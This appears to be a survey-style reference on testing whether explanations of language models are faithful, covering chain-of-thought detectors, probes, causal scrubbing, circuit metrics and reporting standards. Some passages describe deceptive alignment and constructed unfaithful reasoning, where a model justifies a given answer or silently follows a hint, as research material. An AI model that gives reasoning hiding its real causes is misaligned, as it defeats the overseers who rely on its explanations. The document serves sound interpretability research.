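| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Whether earlier text supports each step | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Step removal | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Step removal deletes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. On correct answers, however, the change was usually larger for the chains of thought that the experts had called unfaithful.

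Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can fill in a missing step, so removing the step barely changes its answer, while a model that is justifying a given answer may depend more on the text. This is plausible, but the experts' labels could also be wrong, and we can't determine from these data which explanation is right.

Removing reasoning was the best test on the edited models and one of the worst here. The two tests differ somewhat, since one replaces all the reasoning and the other deletes one step at a time. Still, the results suggest that how good a test appears depends heavily on how researchers obtained their labels.

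### Constructed and annotated cases compared

Angdembay and colleagues also asked whether unfaithful reasoning that researchers produce on purpose resembles the reasoning that the experts had labelled. They constructed it in two ways, mainly using mathematics problems:

- Instructed cases. They gave the model the correct answer and told it to write a convincing justification. For comparison, they used problems that the model had solved itself.
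- Hinted cases. They took problems that the model had got wrong and added a hint suggesting the correct answer. They kept the chains of thought that switched to this answer without mentioning the hint.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to recognise each kind of constructed case. If constructed and annotated cases share something inside the model, a probe trained on one should work to some extent on the other.

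Probes recognised the instructed cases in all seven models tested. But when Angdembay and colleagues applied the probes to the experts' labels, the results were indistinguishable from chance in the two models they checked. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC was 0.431 on wrong answers and 0.557 on correct ones.

Probes trained on the hinted cases did slightly better. For Llama, they scored an average of 0.616 on the experts' labels for wrong answers, which was statistically significant. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they scored 0.484. When the hinted cases came from logic questions instead of mathematics, the probes worked for Qwen but not for Llama.

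The hints may not have caused all the switches. Llama solved 59% of the same problems when asked again without a hint, so some of its original errors may have been due to chance. Among the 47 problems it got wrong on two further attempts, the average AUROC was similar (0.596), but with so few cases it was no longer significant.

This result is good evidence that not every convenient way of constructing test cases is adequate. A detector developed on instructed justifications could perform very well on them and still be useless on the cases the experts found. The result is weaker evidence that the hinted cases are realistic, because matching the experts' labels supports that conclusion only if the labels are accurate.

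### From built cases to ordinary models

Suppose a test catches 170 of 200 unfaithful explanations in built cases, or 85%. To use this figure for an ordinary model, someone has to make the following argument:

1. The test catches about 85% of unfaithful explanations in the built cases.
2. Unfaithful explanations from the ordinary model are about as easy for the test to catch.
3. Therefore the test catches about 85% of those too.

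The usual margin of error, here roughly 79% to 89%, covers only the first step. The second step is an auxiliary assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. A made-up word that determines the label by itself is an unusually clear influence, while an ordinary model may combine many weak ones. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP was better at revealing large watermarks than small ones, so a success rate measured on large watermarks would overstate its success on small ones.

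A single failure on a model built to have known reasoning refutes the claim that an explanation method always finds the important words. But a claim about how often the method misses such words in ordinary models also needs evidence that results from built models carry over to ordinary ones.

Similar results across many constructions would support the second step. It would be more reasonable to expect a catch rate of about 85% on an ordinary model if the rate stayed near that level as researchers varied the size of the planted feature, the number of words involved, the task and the model. So far, the results have varied a lot. Mohammad and colleagues report that every existing detector they tried lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when they moved it to other subjects, models or languages.

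A more direct check would use shortcuts that nobody planted. Researchers know that some IMDb classifiers rely on ratings like "3 out of 10", because changing the rating changes the output. The planted pairs of words were meant to imitate this kind of shortcut. If the saliency methods that found the planted pairs also highlighted the ratings, and the methods that missed the pairs also missed the ratings, then the results on planted shortcuts would have correctly predicted how the methods perform on an ordinary model. Several correct predictions like this, made before anyone looked at the saliency maps, would be much better evidence than another test with a planted word.

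## Does looking inside the model remove the limit?

Most faithfulness tests change a model's input or its written reasoning, then look at its output. Some researchers think such tests can never establish faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the computation in between, and Parcalabescu and Frank have called for tests that examine that computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* similarly argues that a test bears directly on faithfulness if researchers change a state inside the model and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

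Mechanistic interpretability is the study of models' internal computations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. One motive is safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety measures based on behaviour can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal.

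Many explanations in this field are circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, often with the connections between them, that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. The most studied circuit is from GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for it in 2023.

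### Swapping values inside a model

Chan and colleagues set out a general way to test such explanations in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Suppose a small model takes three numbers and says whether the first or the second is greater than 3. It has four parts, A, B, C and D. Someone proposes that A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D answers "true" if either check succeeds. C and the third number supposedly don't matter. The test has six steps:

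1. Write down what each important part computes, and treat everything else as unimportant.
2. Choose an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
3. For each important part, find other inputs on which it should have the same value. A's value on (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable with its value on (5, 6, 7), because 8 and 5 are both greater than 3. B's values on those inputs should not be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
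4. Replace each important part's value with its value on one of these matching inputs, chosen at random. For an unimportant part such as C, use its value on any input.
5. Run the rest of the model with the swapped values and record how well it answers the original question.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average with the original model's.

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should make little difference. But if A passes on the exact size of the first number and D uses it, swapping in the value for 8 could change the answer. The method works back from the output, making as many swaps at once as the hypothesis allows.

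Some researchers remove a component by setting its value to zero or to its average. Chan and colleagues prefer to use values the component produces on other inputs, because a zero might put the model in a state it never normally enters, much as deleting words can create strange inputs.

They tried the method on a small model that checks whether a string of parentheses balances. Their hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with "(" and has as many opening as closing parentheses, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. They scored the hypothesis on a scale where 0% is the model's performance with shuffled labels and 100% is its normal performance. The score was 88% when they added details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they added details for the third, and 72% when they added both. The more detailed hypotheses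 allowed more swaps, so they could fail in more ways.

The method also exposed a problem with a simple account of induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The account recovered only 35% of a two-layer language model's performance. After the researchers allowed information to travel by additional routes, it recovered 86%.

### What does a surviving hypothesis show?

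A hypothesis that explains almost nothing can get a perfect score. If the hypothesis is that every part of the model matters, and that every difference in a part's value matters, the test can swap only identical values, so the model behaves exactly as before. Passing the test is therefore informative only if the hypothesis allowed swaps that could have damaged performance.

Redwood Research calls the score a "reasonable proxy" for faithfulness, but warns that the test may not reject a hypothesis that is importantly false or incomplete. One reason is that the test checks only which inputs are interchangeable. Suppose the example uses only whole numbers and the first is never 4. "Greater than 3" and "greater than 4" then allow the same swaps, so a wrong description of A would score as well as the right one.

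A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving something out. Some models use a rule of thumb together with a second mechanism that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, the second mechanism only hurts performance. A hypothesis that omits this mechanism can make the rule look more effective than it is, which may hide other parts of the model that the hypothesis is missing.

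A false hypothesis can even raise the model's score. The researchers imagine a game where each question has two possible answers and the model has no idea how to work out which is correct. In easy rounds, it gains 2 points for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, it gains 10 for a correct answer and loses 20 for a wrong one. It can always say "I don't know" for 0 points. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

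Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. To test this on a hard round whose answer is 1, the method swaps in the model's output from other rounds where it should have answered 1 if the claim were true. Half of those are hard rounds, where the model declined to answer. The others are easy rounds where it guessed 1. The altered model therefore answers half the hard rounds, all correctly, and its average score rises to about 2.6 points.

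Chan and colleagues think an adversary could catch such mistakes by adding details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. They regard a successful explanation as an argument that later arguments might overturn, much like a corroborated theory in Popper's sense.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. In a later comment under the post, one of the method's authors wrote of its percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This author would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%, but thought that at the actual scores the explanations might be nearly useless. The team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the results.

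### Scores depend on how researchers remove the rest

A more common test removes everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. For the IOI circuit, the score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the correct name:

Score = (F(Mary) − F(John)) / (M(Mary) − M(John)) × 100%

F is the raw score, or logit, that the circuit gives each name, and M is the full model's. A score of 100% means the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. If the full model prefers the right name, a negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong one.

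Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied three choices in the test. They removed either whole components or only the connections between them. They replaced the removed values with either an average over other prompts or the values from a single prompt. They made these replacements either at every word or only at the words the circuit didn't cover. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. One of the combinations that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

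Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and by 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's gives 90%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 112.5%. Scores also varied between prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

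Some of this variation arises because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied tiny models whose algorithms were known because researchers had compiled them from short programs. In one model, a connection carried information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input preserves that information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the value to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential.

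An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against an answer key made up of the connections that matter when values are set to zero. The methods instead replaced values with ones from other inputs, and all three missed some of the connections in the key. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to use the same kind of replacement, and had all three methods work on connections, each method recovered the circuits perfectly.

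They conclude that the removal method partly defines the task. Zeroing suits someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while averaging over similar prompts suits someone who wants only the part that chooses between the names. A low score under one method may therefore not refute a circuit proposed for the other task.

### The worst inputs

Because an average can hide serious failures, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which circuits did worst. It tested the IOI circuit and two others: one that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and one that predicts the next parameter in a description of a Python function.

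For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 inputs that supplied replacement values for everything outside the circuit, for a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities and the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
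| Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model were certain of a word and the circuit gave it a probability of 1%, the divergence would be about 4.6, assuming natural logarithms. The IOI circuit's average divergence was higher.

Its worst failures often involved romantic gifts, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit may become active in those sentences. The circuit for predicting later years did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely completion matched the full model's.

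This test was harsher than earlier tests of the circuits. The replacement values could come from a sentence with a different place and gift, not just different names as in the original IOI data. KL divergence also counts every difference in the predicted words, while the original IOI score measures only the preference between two names. The large averages are therefore weak evidence against the narrower claim that the circuit usually chooses the right name. The romantic sentences are still a useful warning, because they were ordinary examples of the task.

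The worst of a million pairs may not be the worst possible, since the IOI data included only eight gifts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th. No similar calculation can bound the error on a kind of sentence that the dataset leaves out.

### What does a certificate certify?

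Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses "certify" in a statistical sense. The evaluator first declares which inputs the claim covers, how to choose the changes to the model's internals, and how to score each trial from 0 to 1. The certified quantity is the average score over those inputs and changes:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is a random input, I is a random intervention and Y is the score. The confidence level in the main experiments is 95%.

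An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will make false claims more than 5% of the time. Asiaee's intervals allow for this. If someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce intervals that contained the true average at every check. The simplest version adds and subtracts this amount after *n* trials:

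√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²)

After 5,000 trials the margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a similar interval that is valid only if the results are checked once. Asiaee also uses a method that gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little.

In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and tested whether the simplified versions behaved like the original. Each trial ran the original and a simplified version on one image, but replaced some of the kept units' values with their values on a second image. Each kept unit had probability *p* of being swapped, and Asiaee made the same swaps in both networks. The score was the share of trials in which the two networks gave the same answer.

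| How the network was simplified | Agreement, *p* = 0.1 | Trials to certify at least 0.90 | Agreement, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the units that vary least | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Drop units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

With *p* = 0.1, a trial swaps about 26 units, and even a network simplified by dropping half the units at random is certified. With *p* = 0.5, a trial swaps about 128 units, and none of the simplified networks is certified. Both results are correct because they concern different sets of interventions. The choice of score also mattered in another test with *p* = 0.5, where two ways of measuring agreement gave 0.674 and 0.578, and their intervals didn't overlap.

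Asiaee also certified five IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads. Each trial ran GPT-2 Small on a corrupted prompt, copied in the circuit's values from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned. The average was 0.964 for the 3-head circuit and 0.972 for the 13-head circuit, and all five were certified at 0.95 or above.

These circuits can't all be the complete explanation. The three heads in the smallest circuit are "name movers", which copy a name to the output. Restoring their values also restores the results of earlier computation in the model that the circuit doesn't describe. Miller and colleagues had pointed out that this kind of test lets information from the original prompt travel through connections outside the circuit.

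The certificates also apply to averages of scores capped between 0 and 1, so a recovery of 300% on a prompt counts the same as 100%. A circuit that failed completely on 5% of prompts, perhaps all the sentences about romantic gifts, but worked perfectly on the rest would average 0.95, enough to certify it at 0.90.

The method certifies only an explanation's average score on a stated test. Asiaee acknowledges that it doesn't show whether the chosen score captures the "desired notion of mechanistic truth", or whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

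### Identifying a state without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, explain a model's internal state in ordinary English. One copy of the model turns an activation, the list of numbers that represents the state, into a short description. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

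The paper argues that a description can identify an activation without correctly saying what it does. Suppose the description is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

Some evidence suggests that reconstruction rewards being close more than being right. Anthropic's researchers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. On average, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. They didn't test claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to verify.

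The paper therefore requires a check that could refute the explanation and is independent of the system that wrote it. Its main example is an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They thought the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". If so, suppressing its internal feature for Texas and substituting one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, this prediction would probably have failed.

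Even in this experiment, the researchers found the features using a second, more readable model trained to imitate the original, and the second model's parts might not match the original's. The check was still partly independent of the second model, because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento".

Researchers can check the written descriptions in a similar way, by editing a claim and seeing whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score never supported that claim. If it does, they can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. In one case, Anthropic's researchers changed a planned rhyme in the description from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

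This shows that the state affects the rhyme, but similar evidence doesn't always settle other claims. According to some of the descriptions, a model believed someone was testing it. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, this signal changed as they expected. But a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would have changed in the same way.

### Which gaps does internal evidence narrow?

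Internal evidence helps most when different processes produce the same outputs. Changing one intermediate value could distinguish the two XOR models, which no test of their outputs can do. But the same ambiguity can arise inside the model, as with "greater than 3" and "greater than 4", or with a belief about being tested and a reaction to artificial prompts. Different circuits can also approximate a model almost equally well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits and reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them barely affected how well they approximated the model.

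A false explanation can still pass internal tests, because they check only necessary conditions, but these tests can be more severe than tests of outputs alone. A hypothesis that specifies exactly what each component does allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The simple account of induction failed badly when researchers tested the routes it proposed, even though it had sounded reasonable. A precise hypothesis that survives many such swaps deserves more confidence than one that only predicts the right answers.

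The problem of untested inputs remains, and looking inside the model adds many more cases to test. There are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, ways to choose which of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads to swap. Testing each choice requires an input to run and other inputs to supply the swapped values. As with deleting words from a review, neither a random sample nor a search for the worst cases can rule out a failure among the untested cases.

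## How should a provisional faithfulness claim be stated?

No test of a model's outputs or internals can certify an explanation method, but researchers still have to report their results. Several have proposed ways to word these reports so that readers don't mistake a passed test for proof. They disagree about whether to use the word "faithful" at all.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured in degrees instead of given as a verdict, and they want a standard for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. A method might meet that standard for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions. It might also meet it only for a group of similar inputs, and people could then rely on its explanations only for those inputs.

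They left the measure for other researchers to work out. But showing that a thermometer is accurate to within half a degree requires a better thermometer to compare it with. Nobody has a better record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so it is unclear what a faithfulness score of 0.8 measures. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, add that the usual tests of saliency maps measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others.

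*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a method as faithful with respect to a named model, a family of interventions and a tolerance *ξ* if the method's scores predict the effects of those interventions to within *ξ*. For example, suppose the interventions mask one word at a time and *ξ* is 0.05. If a saliency map predicts that masking "great" will lower the probability of "positive" by 0.30, the actual drop should be between 0.25 and 0.35. The definition also requires developers to have trained the model on the altered inputs, or otherwise prepared it for them, so that these inputs aren't out of distribution.

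This kind of error is measurable, but it covers only the effects of the chosen interventions. If the interventions are edits to the input, the two XOR models would still receive identical scores. Someone also has to choose *ξ*. A developer looking for bugs might accept an error of 0.2, because a false lead wastes only an hour. An auditor checking whether a model uses gender would need a much smaller error. Anyone who claims that a method is "sufficiently faithful" should therefore state what it is sufficient for.

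### Reporting self-consistency instead

Parcalabescu and Frank would drop the word "faithfulness" when reporting current tests of language models' explanations, and they do so for their own measure, CC-SHAP. They also doubt that looking inside the model would settle whether an explanation is faithful, because it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer could differ from those behind its explanation before the explanation stopped being faithful.

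Under this rule, a paper would report that 65% of LLaMA 2-7b's explanations on e-SNLI were self-consistent when someone inserted a word, rather than calling them faithful. This wording is more accurate, and a newcomer is less likely to mistake it for a guarantee.

However, few people care about self-consistency for its own sake. A judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend needs to know whether it gives the model's actual reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary for most uses of explanations, with exceptions such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. If a paper reports only self-consistency, the judge has to work out what that implies about faithfulness, which the researchers are much better placed to do. Self-consistency is also evidence of faithfulness whenever unfaithful explanations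 are more likely than faithful ones to contradict themselves.

The new name, "self-consistency", doesn't suit every test either. Weight randomisation, for example, compares maps of two different networks. It would be better to name each result after the condition tested, such as "mentions the inserted word" or "changes when the weights change", and to argue separately for any conclusion about faithfulness.

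This would change many papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should provide. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the 25 they checked.

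### Claims that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They demonstrate this by improving a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond more strongly to one feature, such as curves, than to others:

- Very weak: feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. "Foundation" is so vague that no result would clearly count against this.
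- Weak: if selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. An experiment could refute this, but such neurons might exist even if they did nothing useful.
- Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- Strong: disabling neurons that are selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If networks instead rely more on features spread across many neurons, disabling the right combination of neurons should lower accuracy further.

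The same steps would improve a claim like "our saliency maps capture the model's reasoning". A stronger version would be that masking the top-ranked word lowers the model's confidence more than masking the fifth-ranked word. It would also include a rival explanation, such as a list of the most emotional words made without looking at the model, and the prediction that masking those words has less effect.

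In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to debugging. They argue that anyone making a claim about what causes a fault should identify a stable part of the model, predict what changing that part will do, and state what would count as success or failure. Many current claims about features inside models don't meet this standard. Changing a feature may alter several behaviours at once, or work on one input but not on a similar one. In one case they cite, researchers used chat data to find a feature for refusing requests, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

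But a claim can be falsifiable and still face only a weak test. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose someone claims that the neuron behind this choice responds to the word "doctor". An experiment could refute the claim by finding a doctor for whom the neuron stays inactive. But if all the doctors in the test sentences are men, and no other men appear, a neuron that responds to men will pass every time. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would test the claim much more severely.

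Researchers who make a falsifiable claim should therefore give some evidence of how severe the test was. Otherwise they could satisfy Leavitt and Morcos's main recommendation with a prediction that was almost certain to succeed.

### Models built for testing

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar change the model to suit the test. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, they train a classifier on masked text, to make such text less strange to it, and then run an erasure test:

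1. Take RoBERTa, a language model that already handles some masked words, and train it for a classification task. Leave half of each batch of examples intact. For every example in the other half, pick a random percentage from 0 to 100 and mask that share of its words.
2. Use an explanation method to rank the words in a test input, and mask the top 10%. Rank the remaining words again, mask the next 10%, and continue until every word is masked.
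3. At each stage, check whether the masked inputs look unfamiliar to the model. A statistical test compares the model's internal numbers with those it produces for randomly masked validation examples.
4. Compare the model's accuracy at each stage with its accuracy when the same number of words are masked at random. The method counts as faithful if its ranking lowers accuracy more, and the area between the two curves measures how faithful it is.

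This training didn't reduce accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. With every word masked, an ordinarily trained classifier did worse than always guessing the most common label, while a classifier trained this way did about the same as that baseline.

The table shows some of the scores for SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. The relative score is 100% if masking the first few words lowers accuracy as much as masking all of them.

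| Explanation method | Area between curves | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, keeping plus and minus signs | −3.7 | −12.2% |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40.4% |
| Integrated gradients, keeping signs | 31.8 | 105.6% |
| Mask each word in turn, keeping signs | 51.6 | 171.3% |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 187.3% |

Relative scores can exceed 100% because some methods separate the words that support an answer from those that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong label, which lowers accuracy further than masking everything. The 187.3% therefore measures how efficiently a ranking reduces the model's accuracy, and doesn't mean that the explanation is almost twice as faithful as a perfect one.

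This is still an erasure test, but its assumption that masking only removes information has better support. Because the model was trained on masked text, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information, so both passes and failures are more informative. The assumption still isn't certain, because the check for unfamiliar inputs can find a problem but can never prove that there is none. The faithfulness test it supports has the same limit.

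A method also only has to beat random masking, so one that reliably found a single influential word and ranked the rest at random could count as faithful. The best-scoring method in the table searches directly for a ranking that does well on the test, so its score needs support from a different test. The results apply only to the newly trained model. A company that wants to explain a classifier already in use would have to replace it with the new one.

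*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as a move from "inherently explainable" models to "inherently measurable" ones. It warns that new designs will come with new arguments for their faithfulness, and that the flaws in these arguments will be hard to spot because the arguments are unfamiliar. It recommends starting with a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that applies to every method of the same type.

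### What recent guidance asks for

Several papers from 2026 propose reporting standards that cover parts of a provisional claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions for explainability papers, including whether any experiment could refute the main claim and whether the faithfulness tests match the paper's stated aim. They count "visualization as validation" as a mistake.

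Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a more detailed list of ten items for methods that divide credit among input features. They say authors should report the model, the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the random seeds and the uncertainty. Authors should also report the method's results on sanity checks, the faithfulness or stability measure used, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting. Neither checklist includes how often a test catches explanations known to be unfaithful.

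*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that when a paper on models' internals claims that a mechanism causes some behaviour, it should list the assumptions behind that conclusion, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. Lin and Liu summarise the reason as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a high faithfulness score may show that a circuit reproduces a behaviour without showing that the proposed mechanism causes it.

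Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it. They chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. A follow-up with 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two reviewers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

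*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that researchers who can't single out one mechanism should present their results as "bounded evidence", stating which explanations the evidence rules out and which remain possible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that researchers confirm claims on inputs unlike those they started with, and estimate the uncertainty when they can't follow good practice.

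These are proposals, and the checklists that authors already fill in can miss the assumptions behind a faithfulness claim. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a completed checklist whose main question about assumptions applies only to theoretical results. The author marked it not applicable because the paper's results are empirical. Someone reporting a faithfulness experiment could give the same answer even if the conclusion depended entirely on an assumption about masked words.

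### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a paper says, "Our method passes three faithfulness tests and is therefore faithful." The method makes saliency maps for a film-review classifier, and the tests are comprehensiveness, sufficiency and weight randomisation. The rewrite below is this reference's synthesis of the proposals, not a published standard, and its numbers are invented.

> We claim that our saliency method finds the most influential words in at least 80% of film reviews. Our best estimate is 89%. The claim covers version 2 of our classifier and English reviews of 50 to 200 words. It concerns which words affect the answer, not how the classifier combines them. We made saliency maps for 500 randomly chosen reviews. A map passed if masking its top 10% of words lowered the classifier's confidence more than masking a random 10%, and if keeping only those words preserved more confidence than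 keeping a random 10%. Sixty maps (12%) failed at least one of these tests. The maps also changed when we randomised the classifier's weights, so the method does not ignore the model. We ran no other faithfulness tests. On classifiers with planted words, where we knew which maps were wrong, 140 of 200 wrong maps and 10 of 200 correct maps failed at least one masking test. We assume that the tests work equally well on ordinary reviews, and that masked text is familiar to the classifier, which we trained on masked reviews. We will withdraw the claim if more than 18% of maps fail in a new random sample, or if the tests detect fewer than 40% of wrong maps on classifiers with more realistic planted features.

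The original sentence did not reveal the 60 failures, because a method can pass on average while many of its maps fail. It also presented comprehensiveness and sufficiency as separate evidence, although both depend on how the classifier handles masked text.

The 89% comes from correcting the failure rate for the tests' own mistakes. If *u* is the share of maps that are wrong, then 70% of those should fail, along with 5% of the correct ones:

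0.12 = 0.70*u* + 0.05(1 − *u*)

This gives *u* ≈ 0.11. Sampling error from using 500 reviews could put *u* anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.16, which is still below the 0.20 that the claim allows. The withdrawal thresholds come from the same equation with *u* set to 0.20. If 20% of maps were wrong, 18% of all maps should fail. For only 12% to fail, the tests would have to catch just 40% of the wrong maps.

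The assumption about ordinary reviews matters more than the sample size. If the tests caught only 30% of wrong maps on those reviews, the same 60 failures would imply that about 28% of the maps were wrong, and the claim would probably be false. A reader who doubts that planted words resemble the influences on an ordinary classifier can see from this how much the claim depends on that resemblance.

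Four paragraphs won't fit in an abstract, but one sentence could give the estimate and its main assumption together: "We estimate that our method finds the most influential words in at least 80% of film reviews, assuming our tests catch errors as often as they do in models with planted words."

Many researchers won't be able to fill in every part. The test's record on known cases is the hardest part, especially for chains of thought, where detectors that worked on constructed examples often did poorly on reasoning that experts had labelled. Without that record, the invented paper would have no basis for the 80% or the 89%. It could still include the sentence, "88% of maps passed both masking tests, and we don't know how often a wrong map would pass."
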